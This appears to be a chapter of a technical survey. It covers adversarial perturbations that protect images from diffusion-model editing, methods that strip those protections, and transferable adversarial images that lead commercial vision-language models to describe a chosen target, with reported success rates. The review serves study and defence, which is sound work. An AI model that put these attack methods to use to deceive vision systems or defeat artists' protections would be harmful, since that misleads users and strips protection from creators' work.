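A latent diffusion model first passes the picture $x$ through an encoder $\mathcal{E}$ to get a latent code $z_0=\mathcal{E}(x)$. In Stable Diffusion, the open model used in most of these experiments, a picture of 512 × 512 pixels becomes a 64 × 64 grid with four numbers in each cell, or 48 times fewer numbers. The model then mixes the code with random Gaussian noise $\eta$:

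$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\;\eta,$$

where $\bar\alpha_t$ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as the noise level $t$ rises. A denoising network $\eta_\theta$ estimates the noise so that the model can remove it over perhaps 100 steps, and a decoder turns the final code into a picture.

To edit a picture, SDEdit adds an intermediate level of noise to its latent code and denoises from there, instead of starting from pure noise. Adding more noise gives the text prompt more influence but preserves less of the original. The user can also mark part of the picture that must stay unchanged. In each case, the denoiser receives the original only as a latent code.

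### PhotoGuard's two objectives

PhotoGuard, which Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023), in *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, introduced, protects a picture in one of two ways. Its encoder attack pushes the latent code towards a target, such as the code of a plain grey picture:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|\mathcal{E}(x+\delta)-z_{\text{target}}\|_2^2.$$

This is the same latent attack used on autoencoders, carried out with PGD. The model then edits something close to a grey square but still follows the prompt. When Salman and colleagues prompted the model to show two men at a tennis match "in a wedding", the result had visible flaws, but the men wore wedding suits.

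The diffusion attack pushes the finished edit towards a target picture instead. If $f$ is the whole process of encoding, denoising and decoding, the owner solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \|f(x+\delta)-x_{\text{target}}\|_2^2.$$

In the same example, this removed the suits too. But $f$ includes a text prompt, which the owner has to choose without knowing what an editor will type. Differentiating $f$ also takes a lot of memory and computation. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values of every denoising step, so memory use grows with the number of steps. Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a 40 GB graphics card, so they backpropagated through only a few steps. With backpropagation through every step, 200 steps of PGD on a 100-step edit would run the denoiser 20,000 times forwards and as many times backwards. The encoder attack needs only 200 passes each way through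 the encoder.

They tested both attacks on Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a budget of 16/255, and compared edits of protected pictures with edits of the unprotected originals. The table gives two of their measures over 60 edits. The Fréchet inception distance (FID) compares two sets of pictures using a classifier's internal features, and is higher when the sets differ more. Structural similarity is 1 for identical pictures.

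| Perturbation | FID | Structural similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 82.6 | 0.75 |
| Encoder attack | 130.6 | 0.58 |
| Diffusion attack | 167.6 | 0.50 |

The similarity of 0.75 between edits under random noise and unprotected edits suggests that any small change to a picture alters its edit noticeably, although Salman and colleagues call the two sets of edits "almost identical". The attacks should therefore be judged against 0.75, not 1. They also searched for a random seed that gave a realistic edit of the unprotected picture, then used that seed on the protected one. A real editor could try other seeds on the protected picture and keep the best result.

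An edit can change by these measures without becoming less convincing. Salman and colleagues found that the diffusion attack made edits match their prompts less well, but *Is Perturbation-Based Image Protection Disruptive to Image Editing?* (2025) reports that protective perturbations can make edits follow the prompt more closely. That would suit an editor who cares more about the new scene than the original details.

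### AdvDM and the denoising loss

Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Example Does Good*, avoid the long chain of denoising steps. They look for a slightly altered picture that the model considers as improbable as possible. This probability is impractical to compute, so their method, AdvDM, raises the loss that developers minimise when they train the model:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_{t,\eta}\,\|\eta_\theta(z_t,t)-\eta\|_2^2,$$

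where $z_t$ is the noisy code of $x+\delta$. At each PGD step, AdvDM draws one random noise level and one random noise pattern, and computes the gradient through a single run of the encoder and denoiser. Over many steps, the random draws approximate the average.

The training loss of a diffusion model is an upper bound on the negative log probability of the image. As with the structured hinge loss, an attacker can raise the bound without raising the quantity it bounds, so the evidence that AdvDM works comes from experiments.

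In one experiment, Liang and colleagues protected 100 photographs of aeroplanes. They then used textual inversion, which learns a new "word" for what a few pictures have in common, and generated 1,000 pictures with the learned words. Precision in the table is the share of generated pictures that resemble the real ones.

| Budget | FID | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | 54.0 | 0.659 |
| 2/255 | 54.5 | 0.295 |
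| 4/255 | 116.8 | 0.090 |
| 8/255 | 186.1 | 0.037 |
| 16/255 | 217.1 | 0.015 |

At 2/255, precision falls by more than half while FID barely changes. From 4/255 upwards, both measures show severe damage. Protecting a picture took 6.3 seconds with 40 steps and 167 seconds with 1,000 steps, but the extra steps raised the FID at 8/255 only to 212.

### The encoder is the weak part

AdvDM's loss measures the denoiser's error, but its gradient reaches the picture through the encoder, so the error could rise simply because the encoder outputs a strange code, not because the attack fools the denoiser itself. To test this, Xue and Chen (2024), in *Pixel is a Barrier*, ran the same kind of attack on diffusion models that denoise pixels directly, without an encoder. They edited each picture with SDEdit before and after the attack. The table gives their results for a budget of 16/255. LPIPS is a perceptual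 distance between the edit and the original picture.

| Model | Denoises | FID, clean | FID, attacked | LPIPS, clean | LPIPS, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Codes | 44 | 225 | 0.22 | 0.68 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Codes | 45 | 226 | 0.20 | 0.62 |
| DiT | Codes | 131 | 220 | 0.44 | 0.70 |
| Guided Diffusion | Pixels | 109 | 110 | 0.21 | 0.26 |
| DeepFloyd IF, stage I | Pixels | 186 | 188 | 0.14 | 0.15 |
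| DeepFloyd IF, stage II | Pixels | 85 | 86 | 0.15 | 0.21 |

The attack ruined the edits of all three latent models but hardly affected the pixel models. PhotoGuard's end-to-end attack and an improved targeted attack also failed on pixel models. DiT's denoiser is a transformer and Stable Diffusion's is a convolutional network, so the type of denoiser doesn't explain the difference.

Xue and Chen's explanation is that the encoder magnifies the perturbation. They cite earlier measurements in which the code changed by up to ten times as much as the picture. Suppose pixel values run from −1 to 1, so that a budget of 16/255 allows a change of about 0.125, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.5. In a pixel model, the perturbation shrinks to 0.09, while the random noise has a standard deviation of 0.71, about eight times as large. The denoiser has been trained to handle noise of that size. If an encoder first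 magnifies the perturbation tenfold, the perturbation shrinks only to 0.88, which is larger than the noise.

The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because the pixel models also differ from the latent ones in training data and resolution. DeepFloyd's second stage works from a small copy of the picture as well as the full one, and Xue and Chen left the small copy unaltered, which must have helped the model resist the attack. A more direct test would add small perturbations to the latent code and check whether the denoiser is robust to them. Still, all three pixel models resisted the attack, so the encoder probably accounts for most of the damage to latent models.

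Shih, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Is Not a Barrier*, report effective attacks on SDEdit with pixel models. Their method targets the denoiser's internal features instead of its final error, and searches for the altered picture through the latent space of a separate autoencoder. They limit the change by how much it affects a classifier's features and don't cap the change to individual pixels, so their result doesn't contradict the failed attacks Xue and Chen found under a fixed $L_\infty$ bound.

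A model that a perturbation doesn't fool can also remove it. Xue and Chen's PDM-Pure adds a little noise to a protected picture, then denoises it with DeepFloyd IF. Protecting pictures using AdvDM with a budget of 16/255 raised the FID of their edits from 166 to 297, and PDM-Pure lowered it to 161, so the protection no longer worked. With a latent diffusion model in place of DeepFloyd IF, the FID stayed at 300 because the perturbation fooled that model too.

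Simpler ways of removing the protection have given mixed results. *JPEG Compressed Images Can Bypass Protections Against AI Editing* (Sandoval-Segura, Geiping and Goldstein, 2023) showed that pictures protected by PhotoGuard's encoder attack could be edited after JPEG compression while keeping the original subject. Xue and Chen used the same compression quality of 65%, but the FID of edits of PhotoGuard-protected pictures fell only from 375 to 359. The two papers used different pictures and criteria, so it is unclear how reliably compression removes the protection.

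### Protecting an artist's style

To imitate an artist, a forger usually fine-tunes a model on examples of the artist's work. Glaze, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth are among the tools meant to prevent this. Glaze perturbs a picture so that its latent code decodes to a picture in another style. *Mist* (Liang and Wu, 2023) combines AdvDM's loss with an encoder loss whose target is a repeating pattern. Liang and Wu claim that its perturbations work against more methods of imitation than earlier ones and are harder to remove. Anti-DreamBooth, originally meant to prevent fake pictures of a person, raises the denoiser's error. All these tools resemble data poisoning because the forger trains on the altered pictures, but the picture's owner computes each perturbation against an existing model, as in any other adversarial attack.

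Glaze's developers reported that imitation succeeded for 6% of protected artwork, compared with 96% of unprotected artwork. In *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024) tested whether such protection works against forgers who try to remove it. They chose five historical and five contemporary artists, protected 18 pictures by each, and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on them. They generated pictures for ten prompts per artist.

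Their forger could use any of four methods before or during imitation:

- Gaussian noising adds a little random noise to the pictures before fine-tuning.
- DiffPure adds noise and lets another diffusion model, Stable Diffusion XL, remove it.
- Noisy Upscaling adds noise and then runs a model that increases resolution. Its developers trained that model on noisy pictures, so it removes the noise and much of the perturbation with it.
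- IMPRESS++ is a more complicated white-box method that also adjusts how the model generates pictures.

Hönig and colleagues showed paid annotators pairs of pictures, one made by imitating protected art and the other by imitating unprotected art. Five people judged each pair for quality, and five for closeness to the artist's style. The success rate is the share of judgements that preferred the picture made from protected art. A rate near 50% means the protection made no visible difference, and a rate near zero means it worked.

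Noisy Upscaling had a median success rate above 40% against each of the three tools. It did about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), whose work the model had probably seen more often in training. With 500 judgements per tool and question, guessing would rarely produce a rate below 45%, so annotators probably still noticed a slight difference. Choosing the best of the four methods for each picture always beat imitation from unprotected art. A real forger can do the same, but the comparison sets four attempts against one, so a 50% success rate no longer indicates equal quality.

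Glaze did poorly even when no one tried to remove its protection. Its developers' figures imply that a picture imitating protected art would be judged better than one imitating unprotected art at most 10% of the time, because this could happen only if the first imitation succeeded (6%) or the second failed (4%). Hönig and colleagues measured 30%. They used a standard fine-tuning script, which differed from the developers' script in its software library, model and settings, none of which an artist can control.

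Protection also varied a lot between artists. Removing it worked least well for artists whom the model imitated poorly even from unprotected pictures, so some of the apparent protection was due to the model's poor imitation. Artists have no way to check how well a tool protects their own work.

### The developers' replies

Glaze's developers had criticised IMPRESS, an earlier removal method, for relying on automatic scores and for working poorly on artists who were not famous. Hönig and colleagues addressed both points by using human judges and the work of contemporary artists. The developers had also said that paid annotators may lack artistic expertise. Hönig and colleagues tried to recruit artists, but most were reluctant to join a study that might expose weaknesses in the tools they used. They argue that ordinary people's opinions matter anyway, because they may buy the art.

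Glaze and Mist both had major updates after the user study, but Hönig and colleagues found that their methods still worked against the new versions. After the researchers disclosed their results, Glaze's developers released version 2.1, designed to resist the specific methods in the study. This update may help protect new pictures, but not those already online.

### Learning what a tool adds

None of the four methods in that study needs to know which tool protected a picture. A forger who does know can run the tool on pictures of their own and learn what it adds. Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025), in *LightShed*, do this with Glaze and with NightShade, a related tool that tries to make models associate artwork with the wrong concepts. They train an autoencoder on pairs of clean and protected pictures until it can output the perturbation alone. According to *Interpreting Structured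 Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), LightShed then measures how much information this output contains. For an unprotected picture the output should be almost blank. If it exceeds a threshold, LightShed flags the picture as protected and subtracts the perturbation:

$$x_{\text{clean}}=x-\hat\delta.$$

LightShed recognised 99.98% of pictures protected by NightShade and raised no false alarms on clean ones. Foerster and colleagues say that it also removes perturbations effectively and that one trained model recognises protections from several tools. The detection rate doesn't measure how well a model can imitate an artist from the cleaned pictures, which Hönig and colleagues' annotators judged.

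LightShed exploits the fact that a public tool leaves similar traces in every picture. The University of Cambridge says people have downloaded Glaze and NightShade almost nine million times, so these traces are easy to obtain. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* suggests using more irregular perturbations, which would vary across the picture and be harder to predict. But as long as the tool is public, a forger can train a new remover on its output. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) argues that forgers can clean the pictures without this training by using a general image-to-image model such as FLUX.

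### A published picture cannot be updated

The owner has to choose a perturbation before the forger chooses a removal method. Replacing the picture on a website later doesn't change the copies that others have already downloaded or archived. A forger can store protected pictures and wait for a better remover or a generator that the perturbation doesn't fool. The owner also has to anticipate every method, because the forger needs only one that works.

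Most other attacks in this report target a fixed model, but here the model can change after the perturbed image is published. Hönig and colleagues therefore conclude that adversarial perturbations cannot reliably protect artists. Their experiments establish this for particular tools, while the argument about timing applies more generally. A perturbation may still delay misuse by someone who makes no effort to remove it, but people who trust it may publish work that they would otherwise have kept offline.

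Salman and colleagues warned from the start that cropping, rotation or filters might disable a perturbation, and that it might not work on later models. They proposed that the companies developing image generators supply the perturbations and train each new model to respond to the old ones, so that these could keep working.

Some researchers have since put protection into the model itself. *Beyond User-Side Defenses* (2026) describes GuardDoor, which fine-tunes a diffusion model's autoencoder so that it reconstructs protected pictures as a fixed pattern. Another method, APDM, changes the model so that users cannot fine-tune it to reproduce particular people or objects. If a model runs only on a company's servers, these changes could last as long as the company keeps them. But anyone who downloads an open model can alter its weights or keep using an older, unprotected model. *Beyond User-Side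 Defenses* therefore studies whether protection survives deliberate changes to the released weights.

### Newer generators and video

Whether protection made on one generator works on another depends on how much the two have in common. Xue and Chen report that perturbations transfer well between latent models, which is consistent with their failed attempt to clean protected pictures with a latent model. But Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5 share an encoder, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to a model with a different encoder. Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX.1 have newer encoders with larger latent codes, and are a harder test.

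*BlurGuard* (2025) tests perturbations made on Stable Diffusion 1.4, with a budget of 16/255, against newer models and SimSwap, a face-swapping system that doesn't use diffusion. The paper reports that protection remained strong and competitive with other methods on all of them. Being competitive with other methods doesn't show how often a determined editor would still succeed.

*Purify Once, Edit Freely* (2026) studies the same mismatch from the remover's side. It tests six kinds of protection made on Stable Diffusion 1.5 against version 2.0 and other editors. Its remover, EditorClean, is a fine-tuned version of FLUX.1, so the model that cleans the picture differs from the one the perturbation was designed to fool. For Step1X-Edit, a transformer-based editor, the researchers recomputed three of the protections. Success on that editor would therefore show that the algorithm works on transformers,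 but it would not show that an already published picture is safe from them.

Many of the strongest image-editing models are available only through a company's interface, which hides their gradients. *MIRAGE* (2026) therefore proposes a different goal, false moderation, in which the perturbation makes the service mistake an innocent picture for forbidden content and refuse to edit it. The attack's target is again a yes-or-no decision. This method would not protect images from an open model without a content filter.

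Other recent work tries to protect images with less computation. Most methods optimise each perturbation from scratch, so the computation grows with the number of pictures. In *Fast and Strong Image Protection against Diffusion Personalization*, Park, Kang and Ahn (2026) instead train a diffusion model once to generate perturbations, then use it on new pictures without further optimisation.

Speed matters even more for video, because a one-minute clip at 24 frames per second has 1,440 frames. AdvDM, at 6.3 seconds per frame, would need about two and a half hours. Hönig and colleagues expect protections for video to have the same weakness as those for pictures, since a published clip is just as hard to recall. If the owner perturbs each frame independently, a forger can also line up nine neighbouring frames and average them, which keeps the scene and shrinks the perturbation to about a third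 of its size. Using the same perturbation in every frame prevents this only while the scene is still. When an object moves, the forger can line up the frames on the object, which misaligns the perturbations so that averaging shrinks them again.

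## Adversarial images for vision-language models

An adversarial image can make a vision-language model describe something that isn't in the picture. In *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models*, Zini, Addad and Kapusta (2026) slightly altered a photograph of a military tank, and Granite-Vision, a small open model, described it as an ambulance. Captioning models in 2017 had the same weakness, but many of today's most capable models run only on companies' servers, so attackers have to make their images on public models and rely on those images also fooling the private ones.

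### From pixels to words

A typical vision-language model has three parts. An image encoder, usually a transformer, divides the picture into a grid of square patches and outputs a vector for each. A connecting layer, the projector, converts these vectors into the same form as the language model's word embeddings. The language model reads them together with the prompt and writes its answer one token at a time. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, write this as

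$$y=L\big(M(f(x)),\,T\big),$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $M$ the projector, $L$ the language model, $x$ the picture and $T$ the prompt.

Many models use an encoder from CLIP, a system trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar vectors. The encoder's output therefore represents much of what an image shows. The language model receives no other information about the image, so it could not distinguish two images with exactly the same encoder output, whatever the prompt.

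### The whole model or only the encoder

An attacker with all the weights can raise the probability of a chosen text $w_1,\dots,w_n$ directly, as in the attacks on captioning models and Whisper:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ -\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p\big(w_t\mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\,x+\delta,\,T\big).$$

In 2023, Schlarmann and Hein attacked OpenFlamingo and similar models end to end. This approach can control the exact words of the output, but every step requires a forward and backward pass through the language model. The loss also depends on the prompt, so the attack may fail when a user asks a different question.

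An attacker can instead bring the encoder's output as close as possible to its output for a target picture, as PhotoGuard's encoder attack does. This needs neither a prompt nor the language model, but the attacker can't control the wording of the response because the target is a picture instead of a sentence. AttackVLM, which Yunqing Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2023, used this idea with CLIP and a similar model, BLIP. Matching the features of a target picture worked better than matching those of a target text.

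Zini and colleagues tested the encoder-only attack on four open models, using 1,000 random pairs of ImageNet photographs and 50 gradient steps. A small language model then judged whether two descriptions had the same content. The budgets in the table are on a pixel scale of 0 to 1.

| Model | Encoder's share of parameters | Targeted, 0.05 | Targeted, 0.20 | Untargeted, 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
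| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 18% | 9.2% | 25.0% | 93.7% |
| Granite-Vision-3.2-2B | 14% | 41.2% | 45.9% | 99.8% |
| FastVLM-7B | 1.6% | 26.4% | 29.5% | 99.8% |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 10% | 2.0% | 1.6% | 93.0% |

The encoder's share of the parameters falls to 0.9% in the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL, which uses the same encoder. The attack on Qwen2-Audio's encoder saved time and memory in the same way, though parameter counts give only a rough estimate of the savings.

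Attacking only the encoder seems to reduce the success rate. Show-and-Fool, which used gradients from a whole captioning model, nearly always produced the exact target caption. The encoder-only attack only had to produce a description with the right content, yet it failed on more than half of the pairs for every model. The models and tests differ too much for a precise comparison. The encoder-only attack may also have been too short, but on three of the four models, quadrupling the budget changed the targeted success rate by less than five percentage points, which suggests that something other than the budget was limiting the attack. Phi-3.5's 2% is therefore weak evidence that it is robust.

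The untargeted attack pushes the encoder's output away from its original value. The distance and its gradient both start at zero, so Zini and colleagues first add a tiny amount of noise. Any wrong description counts as a success, but some successes may be errors by the judge, which could label two accurate descriptions of a busy street as different. Neither table of success rates includes a baseline with random noise of the same size, which would have shown how often this happens. The budgets of 0.05 (about 13/255) and 0.20 (51/255) are also large.

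### M-Attack

An attack on a commercial model has to transfer in two stages. Zhang and colleagues explain that the perturbation must change the output of an unknown encoder, and that this change must survive the projector and language model. They describe end-to-end perturbations as typically specific to one model, but matching a single encoder is not enough either. They compared the 20% of image patches that mattered most to a CLIP encoder with the 20% that mattered most to LLaVA, an open vision-language model. The intersection over union was about 0.11, the value expected for two random selections of that size (0.04/0.36).

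Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, found that AttackVLM succeeded on only 2% of 100 image pairs against GPT-4o. Their own method, M-Attack, published in March 2025, succeeded on 95%. It maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{c,c'}\left[\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\cos\Big(f_j\big(c(x+\delta)\big),\,f_j\big(c'(x_{\text{target}})\big)\Big)\right],\qquad \|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

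Here $f_1,\dots,f_m$ are public encoders, and $c$ and $c'$ are random crops. Each crop covers 50% to 100% of a picture and is enlarged to full size. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. At each of 300 steps, the attacker draws a new pair of crops and takes a small sign step, as in PGD. The usual budget is 16/255.

Without crops, the attack reached the highest similarity to the target on the source encoders but had the lowest success rate on the commercial models, which suggests it had overfitted to the source encoders. Cropping shifts and enlarges the picture at every step, so it favours patterns that look like parts of the target over patterns that work in only one position. Li and colleagues found that failed perturbations from earlier methods resembled uniform noise, while M-Attack's contained visible details of the target, especially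 near the centre, which most crops include.

Cropping the altered picture made the attack more successful, while cropping the target made little difference. Rotating or shifting the altered picture also worked fairly well, but changing its colours did not. Crops covering 10% to 40% of the picture lowered the success rate on GPT-4o to 57%, probably because many of them missed the main subject.

Using several encoders also reduces overfitting, because a pattern that exploits a quirk of one encoder may not work on the others. Li and colleagues used three CLIP models with patches 14, 16 and 32 pixels wide. Small patches gave the perturbation finer detail, and large ones gave it better overall structure. Attacks on different commercial models depended on different encoders. Leaving out the encoder with the smallest patches lowered the success rate on GPT-4o from 95% to 66%, while leaving out the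 one with the largest patches lowered it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 26% to 3%.

### What the successors change

M-Attack's gradients are very noisy. *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that the gradients from two crops had a cosine similarity below 0.1 when the crops' intersection over union was below 0.8. A transformer encoder divides its input along a fixed grid, so shifting a crop even slightly changes the contents of every patch.

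Their method, M-Attack-V2, averages the gradients of ten crops at each step. If one crop's gradient has variance $\sigma^2$ and the crop-specific parts have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the variance of the average over $K$ crops is at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+\frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2.$$

Suppose the crop-specific part of a gradient has 40 times the squared length of the part that all crops share, and $\bar\rho$ is zero. Two single-crop gradients then have a similarity of about 1/41, or 0.02. Averaging ten crops reduces that ratio from 40 to 4, so two such averages have a similarity of about 1/5. Zhao and colleagues measured similar values between successive steps, almost zero for M-Attack and about 0.2 for M-Attack-V2.

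M-Attack-V2 also crops the target image only mildly. Cropping the altered image gives new views of the perturbation, but heavily cropping the target changes the attack's goal. The method adds two similar images from COCO, a large photograph collection, carries gradients over from earlier steps as momentum, and uses four CLIP encoders. Removing the averaging over crops lowered the success rate by 14 percentage points on GPT-6 Luna and 11 on GPT-6 Astra. Removing momentum lowered it by 12 points on Luna but raised it by 2 on Astra.

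Zhao and colleagues report that M-Attack-V2 takes 24 seconds per image, compared with 22 for M-Attack. They timed M-Attack-V2 with two crops per step, but their main results use ten, which by their formula requires five times as much computation.

Other successors use more of what the encoders compute. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (Nie, Zhang et al., 2026) introduces O-Attack, which matches the target at several late layers instead of only the last, and uses captions as well as the target picture. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin et al., 2026) introduces IAU-FOA, which matches groups of patches in the altered picture to similar groups in the target. IAU-FOA also varies brightness and colour balance during the attack so that the perturbation survives such changes.

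### Results on commercial models

The table shows targeted success with a budget of 16/255 on 100 image pairs. Dates refer to the M-Attack result.

| Target model | Reported | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | March 2025 | 95% | 99% |
| GPT-4.5 | March 2025 | 95% | – |
| o1 | March 2025 | 94% | – |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | March 2025 | 78% | – |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 29% | – |
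| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking | March 2025 | 35% | 67% |
| GPT-5, low reasoning effort | 2026 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Autumn 2026 | 40% | 60% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Autumn 2026 | 40% | 61% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Autumn 2026 | 24% | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Autumn 2026 | 85% | 97% |
| Grok 4.7 | Autumn 2026 | 95% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Autumn 2026 | 88% | 95% |

Newer models are not consistently harder to fool. OpenAI's models went from among the easiest targets to the hardest, while Anthropic's became easier to fool. The judge was GPT-4o for the earlier models in Zhao and colleagues' tests and GPT-6.1 Sol for the autumn ones, so small differences between old and new rows mean little.

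Results from 100 pairs are also imprecise, since a 60% success rate has a margin of about 10 points either way from sampling error alone. For M-Attack-V2 on GPT-6 Luna, the paper reports 76% in its main comparison but 58% at the same budget of 16/255 in its tests of different budgets. Its tests on 1,000 pairs are more reliable, and the rates are somewhat lower: 53% on Astra, 52% on Sol, 61% on Luna, 88% on Gemini 3.8 Flash and 97% on Grok 4.7.

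Nie and colleagues report that, with the same three source encoders, O-Attack had an average success rate of 77.1% on ten commercial models, compared with 36.2% for M-Attack. O-Attack succeeded 77.2% of the time on GPT-5.4 and 81.6% on Claude 4.6, compared with 29.1% and 42.8% for M-Attack.

Longer reasoning doesn't reliably prevent these attacks. M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 100% of pairs against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort, 96% at medium and 99% at high. Text reasoning starts from the encoder's output, so it can't correct the encoder's errors. OpenAI's o3 can also zoom in on parts of a picture and sometimes flagged suspicious marks, but its answers still matched the target, and the attack succeeded 98% of the time. Making the encoder robust would address the weakness more directly.

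JPEG compression did little to stop M-Attack-V2, which still succeeded on 97% of pairs against GPT-4o and 68% against Claude 3.7. Purifying the images with DiffPure lowered these rates to 72% and 20% at a light setting and to 7% and 6% at a strong one, but the strong setting nearly redraws the image.

### What counts as success

These success rates depend on a judge model. In Li and colleagues' procedure, the commercial model describes the altered picture and the target picture, and a language model scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. The attack succeeds if the score exceeds 0.3. The judge's instructions define scores from 0.3 to 0.5 as "related but not highly similar", with the same general theme, and require the same subject only for scores of 0.5 or higher. An attack could therefore count as a success even if the model doesn't name the target's main subject.

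Li and colleagues also report M-Attack's success on 1,000 images at stricter thresholds.

| Threshold | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 86.8% | 76.3% | 19.4% |
| 0.5 | 61.4% | 44.4% | 5.5% |
| 0.7 | 39.9% | 28.4% | 3.1% |
| 0.8 | 23.4% | 15.0% | 1.7% |
| 0.9 | 5.6% | 2.2% | 0.5% |

Under the 0.5 criterion, M-Attack still fooled GPT-4o on most images, but the claimed success rate of over 90% holds only under the loosest criterion and on the smaller set of images.

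A second measure uses keywords that people wrote for each target, such as "kid, eating, cake". A language model checks which of these keywords, or words with similar meanings, appear in the description. With M-Attack, GPT-4o's description contained at least one keyword for 82% of the pictures, but all the keywords for only 13%. With M-Attack-V2, the description contained all the keywords for 20% of pictures on GPT-6 Astra and 48% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures better reflect how completely the model described the target scene.

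Neither paper's comparisons include unaltered pictures or random noise, but AttackVLM serves as a rough control because it almost never works. Its success rate was between 0% and 5% on all six models from autumn 2026, so the judge rarely gives a similarity score of 0.3 by chance. Chance matches are more common with the loosest keyword measure, as AttackVLM's pictures matched at least one keyword 11% to 18% of the time.

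In October 2026, Jia and colleagues reported that IAU-FOA, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 300 steps, had an average success rate of 66.7% on 1,000 image pairs across three GPT-5.6 models, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. If the success threshold was 0.3 and the scores were distributed like M-Attack's on GPT-4o, the rate would fall to about 47% at a threshold of 0.5 and 18% at 0.8. OpenAI's models make up three fifths of the average, and success rates may vary widely between models, as M-Attack-V2's did on 1,000 pairs, from 52% to 97%.

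The choice of source models also affects an attack's success rate. Jia and colleagues used three CLIP encoders, the image encoder DINOv2 and the small vision-language model InternVL3-1B. When Zhao and colleagues added the last two to M-Attack-V2, its success rate rose by 13 percentage points on GPT-6 Astra, 14 on GPT-6.1 Sol and 7 on GPT-6 Luna. An attack that uses all five models could therefore beat one that uses only CLIP encoders, even if its objective is no better.

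### How visible the changes are

Smaller perturbations are much less effective, particularly on OpenAI's models. The table shows M-Attack-V2's success in Zhao and colleagues' tests of different budgets.

| Budget | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 13% | 20% | 19% | 57% | 20% |
| 8/255 | 44% | 51% | 49% | 98% | 69% |
| 16/255 | 68% | 64% | 58% | 100% | 94% |

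Zhao and colleagues also showed people 25 altered and 25 clean pictures and asked them to label each one. At 16/255, participants recognised 42% of the altered pictures and wrongly flagged 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255, they recognised 27% and wrongly flagged 7%. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the altered pictures passed at 16/255, but participants could clearly see something in many of the others. Participants were looking for changes, so people casually scrolling past the pictures would probably notice fewer.

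In another test, participants saw 40 pictures, all altered at 16/255 by one of four attacks. The researchers told them that exactly half were altered and asked them to pick those 20. Participants picked 32% of M-Attack-V2's pictures, 30% of M-Attack's and 84% of those from an earlier method, AnyAttack. Because everyone had to pick half the pictures, these rates show only how visible the attacks are relative to each other. A visibly altered picture could go unpicked if 20 others looked worse.

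## Why some perturbations work on other models and others do not

An adversarial image made on one classifier often fools another because the two have learned similar functions. Networks trained on similar data for the same task give most pictures the same label, and their losses tend to rise in similar directions. In the earlier FGSM example, a change of 0.1 to each input lowered the score of a linear classifier with weights 2, −1, 3 and −2 by 0.8. If another classifier has weights 1.5, −1, 2 and 1, the same change lowers its score by 0.35, compared with 0.55 for an attack made directly on it. The two sets of weights differ in sign at only one input, so the changes to the other three still lower the score. An attacker can also make the functions more alike by training a copy of the target, as Wallace and colleagues did with commercial translators.

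Transfer should therefore be harder when the attacker wants a specific label. Two classifiers may both stop labeling a picture as a dog but give it different new labels. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, a basic attack on several source networks at once made ViT mislabel 32.2% of images and Swin, another transformer, 65.3%. In the targeted tests, the basic ensemble attack produced the chosen label on 0% of images for ViT and 0.9% for Swin. Targeted transfer is still possible. L2T, which combines several image transformations, reached 41.5% on ViT and 84.3% on Swin with examples made on ResNet-50 alone.

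### One function in two sets of coordinates

Similar functions don't guarantee similar internal workings. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, argue that this is why some attacks fail to transfer. They compare attacks on a model's input with attacks on its representation, the vector of numbers that the network computes on the way to its answer. Let the source network compute

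$$f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x),$$

where $\phi(x)$ is a representation with $H$ numbers and $w$ is a vector of weights that turns it into an output. The target network uses the same representation in different coordinates:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\top}w,$$

where $Q$ is an invertible matrix. The two changes cancel, so $\tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w^{\top}QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x)$ for every input. If an attacker alters the input, both networks output $f(x+\delta)$ and the attack transfers perfectly.

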